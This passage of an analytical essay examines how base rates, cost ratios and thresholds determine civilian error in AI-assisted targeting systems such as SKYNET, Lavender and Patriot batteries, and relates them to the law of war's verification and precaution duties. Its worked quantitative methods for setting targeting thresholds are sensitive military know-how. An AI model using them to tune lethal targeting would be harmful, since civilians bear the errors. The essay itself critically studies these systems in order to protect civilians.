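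Christian Grothoff and J. M. Porup (2016), in *The NSA's SKYNET program may be killing thousands of innocent people*, argued that even these rates were too optimistic. The NSA had trained the system on six couriers and tested whether it could find the seventh among 100,000 randomly chosen phone users. The couriers came from one connected group, but a random sample of less than 1 per cent of the population leaves out most of an ordinary person's friends and relatives. The couriers would therefore stand out more in the test than in the full data. Patrick Ball, a statistician at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, told them that there were too few known cases to train and test such a model properly.

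The numbers support Ball. A detection rate of about one half, measured on seven people, is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 20 to 90 per cent. A false positive rate of 0.008 per cent in a sample of 100,000 means that eight people were wrongly flagged.

The title of Grothoff and Porup's article overstates the evidence. The slides describe a search for couriers and do not show that the United States attacked anyone because of a score. Martin Robbins objected in the Guardian that intelligence agencies generally want to follow a courier to his leaders, which killing him would prevent. A list with a precision of 10 per cent may help analysts choose whom to investigate next, but it could not justify an attack under any reading of the doubt rule.

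One of the slides shows what a false positive can look like. A top-scoring phone belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's Islamabad bureau chief, who had interviewed al-Qaeda's leaders. He denied belonging to the group. A reporter who covers militants travels to the same places as a courier and calls some of the same people. The false positive rate for the whole population is therefore a poor guide to the risk for someone in his job.

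### Patriot batteries in 2003

Rarity causes the same problem when the targets are objects. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot air defence batteries, which can classify and engage targets largely automatically, shot down two allied aircraft. They hit a British Tornado on 23 March, killing both crew members, and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing its pilot.

In its *Report of the Defense Science Board Task Force on Patriot System Performance* (2005), the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, counted about 41,000 coalition flights and nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that Patriot batteries engaged. It described the ratio of friendly to enemy objects as 4,000 to 1, a cautious rounding of the roughly 4,600 to 1 that those counts give.

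The batteries destroyed two friendly aircraft in 41,000 flights, an error rate of 0.005 per cent, which is lower than any rate reported for SKYNET or implied for Lavender. They also engaged nine missiles, so two of their 11 engagements, or 18 per cent, were wrong. The error rate is approximate, because some flights never came near a battery and others passed several. Even so, when friendly flights outnumber missiles by thousands to one, a very low error rate can still make a large share of engagements wrong.

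The base rate also differed by type of object. Iraq's air force stayed on the ground during the invasion, so no aircraft in the sky was an enemy. When the base rate is zero, every flag is wrong, however good the classifier is. The Tornado was shot down because the system classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The British inquiry found that the criteria for this class were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq might have had. It also found faults in the identification equipment that should have marked the aircraft as friendly. Narrower criteria might have saved the Tornado's crew without any improvement in the radar.

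### Estimating a base rate that nobody knows

An attacker has no census of enemy fighters. Intelligence agencies estimate the size of an armed group from sources such as captured documents, payrolls, intercepted messages and interrogations, and their estimates can differ by a factor of two or more. The classifier's own output can be used instead only if the classifier's error rates are already known.

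Epidemiologists face the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction in 1978. If q is the share of people the test flags, the base rate is

b = (q − f) / (d − f)

Suppose a system flags 37,000 of 2.3 million people and detects 90 per cent of targets. With a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent, the formula gives about 38,600 targets. At 1 per cent it gives only about 15,700, and at 1.6 per cent about 200. Unless the developers have measured the false positive rate separately and very precisely, they therefore cannot tell whether a long list reflects many targets or many mistakes.

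The way a system learns can introduce the same uncertainty into its scores. According to Woodcock and Rehak, Lavender used positive-unlabelled learning, in which the developers label a few confirmed militants and leave everyone else unlabelled, including both civilians and undiscovered militants. Charles Elkan and Keith Noto (2008) showed in *Learning classifiers from only positive and unlabeled data* that such a classifier estimates the chance that someone is a known militant. The developers must divide that estimate by the share of militants who are already known to get the chance that the person is a militant at all.

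Suppose 3,000 militants are known and a person's raw estimate is 0.08. If there are 30,000 militants in total, the known share is 10 per cent and his probability of being a militant is 0.8. If there are 20,000, the known share is 15 per cent and his probability falls to 0.53. Changing only the assumed number of militants changes whether he is judged much more likely than not to be one.

The correction also assumes that the known militants are a random sample of all militants, which is unlikely in an armed conflict. B. told Abraham that Israel had not routinely tracked junior operatives before the war. The confirmed cases probably included too many senior figures, while most of the people on the resulting list were supposedly junior.

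### Narrowing the pool and widening the definition

An attacker can raise the base rate by scoring fewer people. Suppose the system in the example of 2.3 million people scores only the 575,000 adult men, and all 30,000 targets are among them. The base rate rises from 1.3 to 5.2 per cent. If the false positive rate among the remaining civilians is still 1 per cent, wrong flags fall from 22,700 to 5,450, and precision rises from 54 to 83 per cent.

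That improvement may not be real. If the classifier already gave women and children very low scores, all 22,700 people wrongly flagged were men, and removing everyone else from the pool does not change who is flagged. The false positive rate among the civilians still in the pool is then 4.2 per cent, and precision remains 54 per cent. Narrowing the pool helps only if it removes people the classifier would otherwise have flagged, which requires information the classifier does not already use.

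The same condition applies to corroboration after a flag. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, recommends confirming a model's identifications with other intelligence, such as phone signals or human sources, unless the model's certainty is close to 100 per cent. By the odds form of Bayes' rule, an independent source that is ten times as likely to implicate a target as a civilian would raise the probability that a flag is correct from 54 per cent to 92 per cent. Phone signals would add much less for Lavender, since Woodcock and Rehak list phone locations and communications among the data available to it.

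Widening the definition of a target raises the reported precision without making the list any better. Suppose a system flags 39,000 people, of whom 27,000 are fighters, 10,000 are police officers and civil defence workers, and 2,000 have no link to the armed group. If the attacker counts everyone who works for the group's government as an operative, precision is 95 per cent. If only the fighters are lawful targets, it is 69 per cent. Both figures describe the same list, with the same number of legally protected people on it.

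Abraham's sources described something similar. B. said that when the army used a broader definition of a Hamas operative, Lavender began to flag civil defence workers and police officers. Another source, who had worked with the team that trained the system, said the training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry. He objected that this taught the system to treat civilian patterns of communication as signs of a militant. A broad definition in the training data can therefore cause errors well beyond the people it was meant to include, because anyone who communicates like them will also score higher.

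Before estimating a base rate, the attacker has to adopt the legal definition of a target, and the people who later check the flags must use the same definition. Otherwise the base rate, the scores and the measured precision apply to different groups of people.

### Carrying a range through the calculation

The base rate is uncertain even under a fixed definition, so a single precision figure looks more accurate than it is. The alternative is to repeat the calculation for each plausible base rate. The table below holds the population at 2.3 million and the detection rate at 90 per cent, and varies the other two quantities.

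| Number of targets | Precision at a false positive rate of 0.05% | Precision at 0.1% | Precision at 0.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 92% | 86% | 66% |
| 30,000 | 96% | 92% | 80% |
| 45,000 | 97% | 95% | 86% |

Precision ranges from 66 to 97 per cent across the table, and another row or column could widen that range. Someone who entered only the middle values would report a single figure of 92 per cent. If the detection rate is also uncertain, it needs its own range. Analysts who can say which values are more likely can draw thousands of combinations at random and report how often precision falls below the required level.

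An attacker who overestimates the number of fighters will think his flags are more reliable than they are. He also has reasons to overestimate, since a large enemy force justifies a large campaign and his superiors may be demanding more targets. A check of whether a list meets the legal minimum should therefore use the lowest plausible number of targets and the highest plausible false positive rate. In the table, those values give the 66 per cent in the top right corner, which means that one in three people flagged is a civilian.

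## Turning the costs of error into a threshold

A commander who knows that one flag in three may be wrong still has to decide whether that is acceptable. That depends on how much worse it is to kill a civilian than to spare a fighter. Decision theory has a standard formula that turns this comparison into a threshold. Statisticians also have an alternative rule for people who cannot or will not make the comparison.

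### The expected-cost rule

Suppose a calibrated classifier gives a person the probability p of being a target, and a flag leads to an attack. Let C_FP be the cost of a false positive and C_FN the cost of a false negative, with correct decisions costing nothing. If the system flags the person, the chance that he is a civilian is 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. If it leaves him unflagged, the expected cost is p × C_FN. Flagging costs no more than not flagging when

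(1 − p) × C_FP ≤ p × C_FN

Solving for p gives the expected-cost rule:

flag if p ≥ C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

In *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023) derive the threshold from how much worse one error is than the other. If killing a civilian is 99 times as bad as sparing a target, the threshold is 99 / (99 + 1), or 0.99.

| Cost of a false positive : cost of a false negative | Threshold | Civilians among 1,000 people who score exactly the threshold |
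|---|---|---|
| 1 : 9 | 0.10 | 900 |
| 1 : 3 | 0.25 | 750 |
| 1 : 1 | 0.50 | 500 |
| 3 : 1 | 0.75 | 250 |
| 9 : 1 | 0.90 | 100 |
| 99 : 1 | 0.99 | 10 |
| 999 : 1 | 0.999 | 1 |

Thresholds below one half suit problems in which a false negative is worse than a false positive. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the example of a bank that refuses a large card payment that is probably legitimate, because a fraud of that size would be expensive. In targeting, the same reasoning would mean attacking someone who is probably a civilian.

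Only the ratio of the two costs matters, since multiplying both by the same number leaves the threshold unchanged, so the costs don't have to be in money. They do have to be measured from the same starting point, and Elkan shows how easily people get this wrong. The cost table published with a well-known set of German loan records assigns the bank a cost of 1 for refusing a good customer and 0 for refusing a bad one, although either refusal leaves its cash unchanged.

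A military planner could make a similar mistake. C_FN is the whole difference between striking a fighter and sparing him, so a planner who adds the harm he would do if spared to the benefit of killing him may be counting the same thing twice. With a false-positive cost of 9 and a C_FN of 1, the threshold is 0.90, but doubling C_FN lowers it to 9/11, or about 0.82. C_FN also depends on what the attacker can do next. If the attacker can look for the fighter again tomorrow, sparing him today may only delay the strike by a day.

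### Where the base rate comes in

The formula does not include the base rate, even though the base rate strongly affects precision, because a calibrated probability already reflects how rare targets are in the population the system is scoring. Adjusting the threshold for rarity as well would count it twice.

The base rate does matter to anyone who chooses a threshold from a graph of the detection rate against the false positive rate. Engineers call this graph a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, and each point on it corresponds to one threshold. Neither rate depends on how many civilians there are per target, so the curve looks the same whether there is one or a thousand. Provost and Fawcett, in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, show that two points on the graph have the same expected cost if the line between them has the slope

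(C_FP / C_FN) × (1 − b) / b

where b is the base rate. Lowering the threshold pays only while the curve rises more steeply than this.

In the invented district of 50 fighters and 950 civilians, (1 − b) / b is 950 / 50, or 19. Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.5 raises the detection rate from 36 to 76 per cent and the false positive rate from 0.2 to 2.3 per cent. The slope between these two points is also about 19, so the change is worthwhile only if killing a civilian is no worse than missing a fighter. The expected-cost rule gives the same answer, because it sets the threshold at 0.5 when the two errors are equally bad.

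If the district had ten times as many civilians, the curve would stay the same, but the real probability for the top group would fall from 0.9 to 0.47. An engineer therefore has to account for the new base rate by either recalibrating the scores or choosing a new point on the curve, but not both.

### Capping one kind of error

The Neyman-Pearson rule does not require the user to assign costs to errors. The user decides which error is more serious, sets a maximum rate for it, and looks for the classifier that makes the fewest errors of the other kind within that limit (Tong, Feng and Li, 2016, *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*). Huang (2026), in *Tightening Control in Neyman–Pearson Linear Classification*, considers the approach well suited to medical screening, where harms such as anxiety and pain are hard to quantify. The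 expected-cost approach gives no explicit guarantee about the rate of the more serious error, according to the review *Imbalanced classification* (2020).

Whom a cap protects depends on which error it limits. In the cancer example of Tong and colleagues, the cap applies to missed cancers. An army that copied this would cap the share of fighters it misses but set no limit on the number of civilians it wrongly flags. In the invented district, finding at least 90 per cent of the fighters would require a threshold of 0.1, which would put 94 civilians on the list. To protect civilians, the cap has to limit the false positive rate. If the army may flag at most 1 per cent of civilians, it must choose the threshold of 0.9, which flags two.

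Such a cap limits the average civilian's risk, but it doesn't set a minimum probability that each person on the list is a target. The rule finds as many targets as possible, so it makes as many errors as the cap allows. A cap of 2.5 per cent would lower the district's threshold to 0.5 and add 40 people who are as likely to be civilians as fighters. The cap also doesn't adjust to the base rate. If a population of 2.3 million included only 300 targets, nine in ten flags could be wrong under a cap of 0.1 per cent. A cap can therefore supplement a minimum probability for each person but cannot replace it.

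Provost and Fawcett describe a way to use a cap fully when it falls between two available settings. For each case, the system picks one of the settings at random, with set probabilities. With a cap of 1 per cent in the invented district, it would apply the lower threshold to about 37 per cent of cases and flag roughly 15 of the 40 people with an even chance. This is mathematically the best use of the cap, and it is harmless when a company is choosing whom to send a catalogue. In targeting, the army would attack some people and not others at random, even though the evidence against them was identical.

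Keeping to the cap is also difficult, because a classifier's true error rate can be higher than its measured one. Tong and colleagues simulated 1,000 data sets and in each one chose the lowest threshold at which the measured error rate was no more than 5 per cent. Only about half of the resulting classifiers had a true error rate below 5 per cent. Huang shows that if developers fit the classifier and set the threshold on the same data, the classifier will exceed the cap on average, because it makes fewer errors on that data than on new data.

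Tong and colleagues' remedy is to hold back some confirmed non-targets, score them, and set the threshold at one of the higher scores. They calculate which score keeps the risk of exceeding the cap below a chosen level, such as 5 per cent. At that level of risk, a cap of 5 per cent requires at least 59 held-back cases. A cap of 0.012 per cent, the rate that made a list 99 per cent correct in the example of 2.3 million people, requires about 25,000.

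### Costs known only as ranges

Staff officers may agree that killing a civilian is worse than missing a fighter without agreeing on how much worse, and they know the base rate only roughly. Provost and Fawcett developed a method for this situation. They plot every available classifier at every threshold on the ROC graph and draw the tightest outward-bulging boundary around the points, called the convex hull. They discard any setting below the boundary because it is never the best choice, whatever the costs and base rate. A range of costs and base rates corresponds to a range of slopes, which narrows the choice to one stretch of the boundary.

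In their example, negative cases outnumber positive ones by five to one, a false alarm costs $10 to $20, and a miss costs $200 to $250. These figures give slopes from 0.2 to 0.5. One classifier is best across that whole range, so the uncertainty about costs hardly affects the choice. For a wider range of slopes, from 0.5 to 3, three classifiers are each best for part of the range.

The same test works for the invented district, where flagging only the top group of 20 is best for any slope between 19 and 171. Suppose the staff think a civilian's death is two to five times as bad as a missed fighter, and that there are 15 to 25 civilians per fighter. The slopes then run from 30 to 125, so flagging only the top group is best across the whole range. If one officer thinks a civilian's death could be 20 times as bad, the slopes reach 500. Above 171 the best choice is to flag nobody, so the disagreement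 is about whether to use the system at all.

The method can expose such a disagreement but cannot settle it. Someone who wants to protect civilians would use the highest plausible cost ratio and the lowest plausible base rate, which together give the steepest slope and the strictest setting. Provost and Fawcett also assume that every error of one type costs the same, though they acknowledge that this is not always true. The assumption may not hold under the law of targeting, because on several readings the acceptable doubt depends on who the target is.

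### A floor, a sliding ratio or both

In these terms, the legal readings amount to three different rules:

- With a fixed floor, the system flags only people whose probability reaches a set minimum, whatever their military value.
- With a sliding ratio, C_FN rises with the value of the target, so the threshold falls. The inequality of Schmitt and Schauss works this way. If the chance that the strike kills is the same for a target and a civilian, their condition becomes p > H / (H + V), where H is the harm of killing a civilian by mistake and V the value of the effect that killing the target would have.
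- With a floor and a sliding ratio above it, which is Haque's approach, the threshold is the higher of the two numbers.

The table below counts the death of a civilian as 1 and uses an invented floor of 0.8.

| Value of removing the target | Sliding ratio alone | Fixed floor alone | Floor with sliding ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 9 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
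| 1/9 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 1/99 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.99 |

If the sliding ratio were the only limit, an attacker who accepts nine civilian deaths for each senior commander killed could strike anyone with a 10 per cent chance of being one. If he attacked 100 people who each had exactly that chance, he would kill about 90 civilians and 10 commanders, which is the ratio he accepts. The ban on speculation would not stop him, because a well-founded estimate of 10 per cent is not speculation.

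Haque's central objection to balancing, in *Killing in the Fog of War* (2012), is that it would allow soldiers to intentionally kill people who are probably, or even almost certainly, civilians. A floor prevents this because the threshold can't drop below it, however great the military value of the target. With a floor of 0.8, sparing a target never counts as more than a quarter as bad as killing a civilian. But a fixed floor alone ignores military value, so it allows an attack on a suspected clerk at 0.8 even though killing him would achieve almost nothing.

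The floor can lead to more deaths. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that a man is about to set off a bomb that would kill 20 people. Leaving him alone means six expected deaths, while attacking him means 0.7 expected deaths of an innocent man. A floor of 0.8 forbids the attack. Haque's moral distinction between killing and letting die supports the floor even here, but someone who counts only deaths will reject the floor. The example matters less for software that compiles lists from phone records, since few people on such a list are about to set off a bomb when the system scores them.

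Another objection comes from *Deontological Distinction in War* (2019), which accepts the floor and sets it at a preponderance of the evidence. It argues that giving extra weight to killing above that level counts the same moral consideration twice. That objection looks weak if the threshold is the higher of the floor and the sliding ratio, because the floor and the extra weight then never affect the threshold in the same case.

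### The ratio behind every threshold

Many people will object that nobody can put a price on a life. Some delegates at the conference that drafted Additional Protocol I objected similarly to the proportionality rule, saying it required comparing values that have no common measure. Schmitt and Schauss call these concerns fair, and the same concerns apply equally to the inequality.

Every threshold implies a cost ratio, whether or not anyone states it. A threshold of t implies that a false positive is t / (1 − t) times as bad as a false negative, so 0.9 implies a ratio of 9 to 1. Elkan points out that standard learning algorithms implicitly use 0.5. An engineer who leaves that default in a targeting system gives killing a civilian the same weight as missing a fighter. A Neyman-Pearson cap on the false positive rate also implies a ratio, which anyone who knows the base rate can work out from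 the slope of the ROC curve at the chosen point.

An outsider can estimate the ratio from counts of errors. In an earlier example, a lower threshold added 17,000 names to a list, of whom 11,900 were militants and 5,100 were not. In terms of harm, adding the whole group makes sense only if a wrong flag is at most 2.3 times as bad as a missed militant.

This reply shows that refusing to state a ratio does not avoid the trade-off, but it does not show which ratio is right or what the person who set the threshold was thinking. A commander who requires a score of 0.99 because he believes the law requires near certainty has not assigned a value to anyone's life. The implied ratio describes the effect of his decision, and only if the scores are calibrated.

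A more practical objection is that whoever sets the costs can produce any threshold they like. Changing the ratio of false-positive cost to false-negative cost from 99:1 to 1:99 moves the threshold from 0.99 to 0.01. The attacker largely decides what a target is worth, and a commander under pressure to find more targets can always assign each one a higher value. Some delegates at the conference had the same fear about proportionality, that a claim of military advantage could easily override the protection of civilians.

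A floor removes the worst part of that range. Within the rest, it helps to fix the cost ratio before anyone sees how many names it produces, and to report results for several ratios. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026), a study of when to offer donated kidneys outside the usual order, fixed seven cost ratios in advance, with thresholds from 0.10 to 0.91. Its main ratio gives a threshold of two thirds, and readers who disagree with that ratio can look up the results for another.

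Stating the ratio also makes later changes easier to challenge. Lowering a threshold from 0.99 to 0.9 makes a missed fighter count 11 times as much against a civilian's death as before, though the adjustment sounds small. With the ratio stated, others can ask the commander what has happened to justify the change.

### Totals and bystanders

The expected-cost rule applies to each person separately. At a threshold of 0.99, up to 1 per cent of flags can be expected to be wrong, or 370 people on a list of 37,000. At a ratio of 99 to 1, the harm of their deaths would exactly equal the benefit of the other 36,630 flags. The rule sets no limit on total deaths, so a ratio that makes one such attack acceptable also makes 37,000 acceptable.

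A cap on the false positive rate has the same weakness. A rate of 0.1 per cent means about one civilian in the invented district and 2,270 in the territory of 2.3 million people. *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (2025) describes a limit on the total instead:

α × FP + β × FN ≤ C

Here FP and FN are the numbers of false positives and false negatives, α and β are the costs of each, and C is the highest total cost the user will accept. Because the sum includes missed targets, an army that misses too many fighters could exceed the limit and then lower the threshold to get back under it. A limit meant to protect civilians should count only false positives. With calibrated scores, staff can check it by adding up 1 − p for everyone on the list. If they accept at most 50 expected false positives, they can list 5,000 people who each score 0.99.

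Whether the total number of errors should matter is debatable. The proportionality rule applies to each attack, and a lawyer could argue that many lawful attacks do not add up to an unlawful one. But the value of a target changes during a war. Killing one more fighter from an army that has collapsed achieves less than killing him at the start, so C_FN should fall and the threshold should rise. A fixed ratio does not allow for this change. A limit on the total also carries a risk, because commanders may treat it as the number of errors they are permitted to make. The limit has to cover the whole campaign, since otherwise each week's new target list could bring a new set of errors.

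Bystanders are a further cost, which the formula leaves out. Suppose an attack is expected to do harm B to people nearby, whoever the flagged person is. The threshold then becomes

(C_FP + B) / (C_FP + C_FN)

With costs of 9 and 1, a B of 0.5 raises the threshold from 0.90 to 0.95. If B is greater than C_FN, the threshold exceeds 1, and no evidence about the person's identity can justify the attack. With these costs, one expected bystander death, which has a cost of 9, would rule out the attack.

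Armed forces decide how many bystander deaths to accept separately from how sure they must be of a target's identity. US military practice includes a "non-combatant casualty value", which *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) uses to set thresholds for acceptable civilian harm when testing language models on military decisions. Suppose an army accepts up to five bystander deaths to kill a certain commander. It then values killing him at five civilian lives or more, and a threshold based only on that value would let it attack anyone with a 17 per cent chance of being him. The same army may insist on near certainty about his identity, which implies that killing the wrong person is about 99 times as bad as failing to kill him.

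The two policies are consistent only if deliberately attacking a person who turns out to be a civilian is worse than killing a bystander incidentally. The law distinguishes these two kinds of killing, and Haque treats the difference as moral too. A planner should therefore not use an army's tolerance for bystander deaths to decide how much doubt about a target's identity is acceptable.

Doubt about identity affects the judgement about bystanders. If the flagged person is a civilian, the attack brings no military advantage. Assessors therefore have to multiply the advantage of hitting a real target by p, the probability that the flag is correct, before weighing it against the bystanders' deaths. If p is 0.7, treating the flag as certain overstates the expected advantage by more than 40 per cent.

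## What the duty of feasible precautions adds

A threshold sets how sure an attacker must be before he strikes. The verification duty also requires him to find out more where he can, so an attack on someone who scores above the threshold may still be unlawful. Under Article 57(2)(a)(i), those who plan or decide upon an attack must "do everything feasible to verify" that the targets are military objectives, that they are neither civilian nor specially protected, and that no other provision of the Protocol forbids the attack. Sari notes that the duty is also customary law, so it binds states outside the Protocol, such as the United States.

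### What "feasible" means

The ICRC offered the drafters two versions of the rule, requiring planners either to "ensure" that they had identified a military objective or to take "all reasonable steps" to do so. The British delegation objected that "ensure" implied an unrealistic absolute duty, and the conference settled on "everything feasible". Sari therefore describes the duty as an obligation of conduct, not of result. An attacker who takes every feasible step has complied even if he kills a civilian, while skipping an easy check breaks the rule even if the person killed was a fighter.

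According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a precaution is feasible if it is "practicable or practically possible" given all the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. Treaties on mines and incendiary weapons use the same definition, and several states, including Canada, Germany and the United Kingdom, declared that they understood the term this way when they ratified the Protocol. New Zealand's military manual lists as factors the reconnaissance available, the quality of the information already held and the risk to the troops who would gather more. How much an attacker must check therefore varies with the situation, as does the required certainty on most readings of the doubt rule.

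At the conference, Switzerland and Austria argued that the duty could realistically apply only to the higher levels of command. The British manual extends it to anyone with discretion over how to carry out an attack, down to a single soldier. An officer who sets a targeting system's threshold influences every attack based on its flags, so he probably has that discretion too.

### Why a high score may not be enough

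Suppose a false positive is nine times as bad as a false negative, which gives a threshold of 0.9, and the system gives a man a score of 0.95. Attacking him at once has an expected loss of 0.05 × 9, or 0.45. Sparing him has an expected loss of 0.95, so the expected-loss rule favours the attack. But a drone overhead could establish whether he is a fighter by watching for another hour, with a 10 per cent risk that he gets away first. Watching has an expected loss of 0.95 × 0.1, or about 0.1, far below the 0.45 for attacking at once. The attacker should therefore watch first, even though the score is above the threshold.

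At a score of 0.99, an immediate attack would have an expected loss of 0.09 and an hour of watching 0.099, so the attacker could argue that the delay was not justified. Real surveillance rarely removes all doubt, which makes waiting less valuable, but the comparison works the same way. The verification duty adds a third option, learning more, to the threshold's choice between attacking and sparing.

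Even when no further check is feasible, the attack must still meet the minimum standards of distinction and proportionality, as Wolf points out. A man with a score of 0.4 does not become a lawful target just because nobody can learn more about him.

### Weighing a precaution against its cost

States cannot normally excuse a breach of the law by saying that compliance was too burdensome. For example, an army may not deliberately bomb a civilian building because sparing it would be expensive. Wolf argues that the word "feasible" makes the verification duty different. In his reading, an attacker must take a precaution if its humanitarian benefit, mainly the number of civilians it saves, outweighs its military burden, which may be delay, extra staff, danger to troops or targets that escape.

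The test applies to the choice of method because analysts working by hand may make fewer errors than analysts using software, though they will process fewer targets. Wolf assumes manual analysis is more accurate only for illustration, and sees no inherent reason why software should be less accurate. If software were more accurate, the same reasoning would favour using it.

The duty also applies to the choice of features. Wolf imagines a more complex set of features that halves the share of wrong flags but takes longer to compute. He compares a system in which two flags in ten are wrong with one in which one in 100 is wrong. The table shows his example for 1,000 flags, assuming every flag leads to an attack. The last row adds the cost ratio of 9 to 1.

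| | Two in ten wrong | One in 100 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Civilians flagged before the change | 200 | 10 |
| Civilians flagged after the change | 100 | 5 |
| Civilians saved | 100 | 5 |
| Extra missed fighters that would cancel the benefit | 900 | 45 |

In the first system, the precaution would be worth taking almost regardless of its drawbacks, because the list contains only 800 fighters and, at that cost ratio, using it without the precaution does more harm than good. In the second system, a delay that let 60 fighters escape would outweigh the harm the precaution prevented, so Wolf's test would not require the precaution.

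However, a low error rate alone does not excuse an attacker from taking further precautions, because their benefit also depends on how many people the system flags. If 1 in 100 flags on a list of 37,000 names is wrong, halving that rate would save 185 people from being wrongly flagged. Better features may need to be developed only once, so their cost need not grow with the list.

Raising the threshold is a precaution too, and when applied to that choice, Wolf's test is a legal version of the expected-cost rule. But the duty to do everything feasible also requires the attacker to consider options that the rule leaves out, such as using better features or examining doubtful cases more closely.

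### Measuring the error first

All of these comparisons require an error rate. An attacker who does not know whether 20% or 1% of flags are wrong cannot tell whether a precaution would save 100 people or five, so he has no basis for calling its benefit too small. Wolf therefore treats measuring the rate as the first possible precaution in choosing features. The attacker also needs the measurement to judge whether he may use the system at all, since a very high error rate that human operators do not correct may make the attacks indiscriminate, and no military disadvantage excuses indiscriminate attacks.

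Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) makes a similar argument about software that armed forces adopt before testing it adequately. An attacker who does not know how a system will behave lacks information that the rules on verification and civilian harm assume the attacker has. Improving the system during a war does not replace testing it beforehand, and withdrawing it after it fails does not help the people it has already harmed.

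Measuring a classifier's accuracy is usually one of the easier precautions. Israeli intelligence staff reportedly checked a sample of several hundred Lavender flags two weeks into a war. If that was practicable then, few armies preparing a list of thousands could plausibly call a similar check infeasible.

### Two objections to the calculation

Wolf's test treats "feasible" as "worth the cost", but in ordinary use the word is closer to "possible". A commander with an idle drone can watch a house for another hour even if he expects to learn little. On a strict reading he must do so, because the treaty requires "everything feasible". The accepted definition gives Wolf some support. It includes humanitarian considerations, which suggests some kind of weighing, since the number of lives a check would save has no bearing on whether the check is possible.

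The definition does not specify how to weigh the two sides. Wolf acknowledges that the comparison need not follow the proportionality rule's standard, and insists only that someone has to decide which side prevails. Two commanders could accept his test and the same error rates and still disagree about whether five civilian lives outweigh a day's delay.

The other objection is to the use of numbers. The ICRC holds that deciding whether a person is a lawful target takes a qualitative judgement in context that nobody can reduce to a formula or a value in a target profile. In its example, a civilian who steals weapons from a military base stays protected if he acts for personal gain, but not while he is doing it to help the enemy. A camera would record the same act in both cases. Human Rights Watch fears that protection will gradually weaken as states accept probabilities in place of legal assessment.

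These are good reasons not to let a score alone decide who is a target. They are weaker against Wolf's use of numbers to compare versions of a system over many cases. An error count cannot show why a particular man stole the weapons, but it is the only way to tell which version puts fewer civilians on the list.

### Time pressure of the attacker's own making

What is feasible depends on the circumstances, so an attacker with little time has to check less. Human Rights Watch argues that a party should not be able to use this excuse if it created the time shortage by choosing a fast, AI-enabled method. It cites Project ASGARD, a British prototype that its promoters described as cutting the targeting process from hours or days to minutes. It also cites the American campaign against Iran that began in February 2026, whose pace senior officials attributed largely to AI-enabled targeting.

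The ICRC takes a similar view of autonomous weapons. An attacker can't excuse the lack of human intervention by saying that the weapon strikes too fast to allow it. If the attacker could feasibly have used a slower weapon that allowed a human to prevent the harm, the law may require using the slower weapon.

An officer who lowers the threshold without adding analysts also leaves less time to check each person. Suppose analysts in the invented district have ten hours to review everyone flagged. At a threshold of 0.9, they have 20 people to check and half an hour for each. At 0.5, they have 60 people and ten minutes for each, and at 0.1, they have 140 people and just over four minutes for each.

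Speed can have military value, for example against a rocket launcher that moves soon after firing. Sari accepts that a human check may slow an attack so much that the attack loses almost all its advantage. The accepted definition of "feasible" does not distinguish between haste the enemy forces on an attacker and haste the attacker chooses, so Human Rights Watch's position is an interpretation of the law rather than its wording.

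Wolf's approach allows for both concerns. An attacker choosing between a fast method and a slow one may count the targets the slow one would lose, but he must weigh them against the additional civilian deaths the fast one would cause. Once he has chosen, he should not use the lack of time again to excuse each check he omits. This argument is strong against an army that works through a list of thousands of names at a pace it set itself, but weak against a ship's crew with seconds to stop an incoming missile.

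### What a state owes before any attack

Almost all precautions are feasible when a state is designing or buying a system, because no troops are under fire, no target is about to escape, and the precautions mainly require money and time. Developers can collect more data, remove features that also match displaced families, check the calibration and show operators the evidence behind each score. But Article 57 applies to those who plan or decide upon an attack, and an engineer working two years earlier may be doing neither.

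Article 36 of the Protocol covers part of this period. It requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The ICRC adds that the reviewer must be able to predict how an autonomous weapon will behave in normal use, and that a change affecting its function or effects requires a new review. Lowering the threshold is plausibly such a change, since it puts more civilians on the list. But the ICRC's paper does not cover decision support systems, so it leaves open whether software that only proposes targets needs the same review.

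Sari cites the legal scholar Kimberley Trapp, who argues more broadly that the verification duty obliges states to develop the means of gathering information, in line with their resources. On that view, the richer a state is, the better the tools it must give its commanders.

Design choices also determine which precautions are feasible later. If the developers do not let operators see the evidence behind a score, the operators cannot check it at the moment of attack. A state that could have added the display cheaply should not be able to use this as an excuse, and neither should a state that chose a method too fast for checks. No treaty says this expressly, but otherwise a state could reduce its duties by buying worse software.

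The obligation must have limits, because developers could always test for another year, and more people would die during the delay if the existing method was less accurate. Wolf's weighing therefore still applies at the design stage. But the benefit of a precaution taken then extends to every later flag, so it is hard to argue that the burden is too great.

### The four parts of verification

Sari divides the duty into four tasks. The attacker must gather information about the possible target and its surroundings, assess how reliable that information is, and decide whether the facts make the person or object a military objective. The fourth task, which Sari calls individuation, is to confirm that the attacker is about to hit the same person or object he investigated. A threshold helps mainly with assessing reliability.

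The duty also continues until the attack. Danish and Norwegian military manuals require current intelligence even for a target already on an approved list. The British manual gives the example of a headquarters that stops being a military objective once its unit has moved elsewhere. A score reflects the data available when the system calculated it, so a high score from last month may not justify an attack today.

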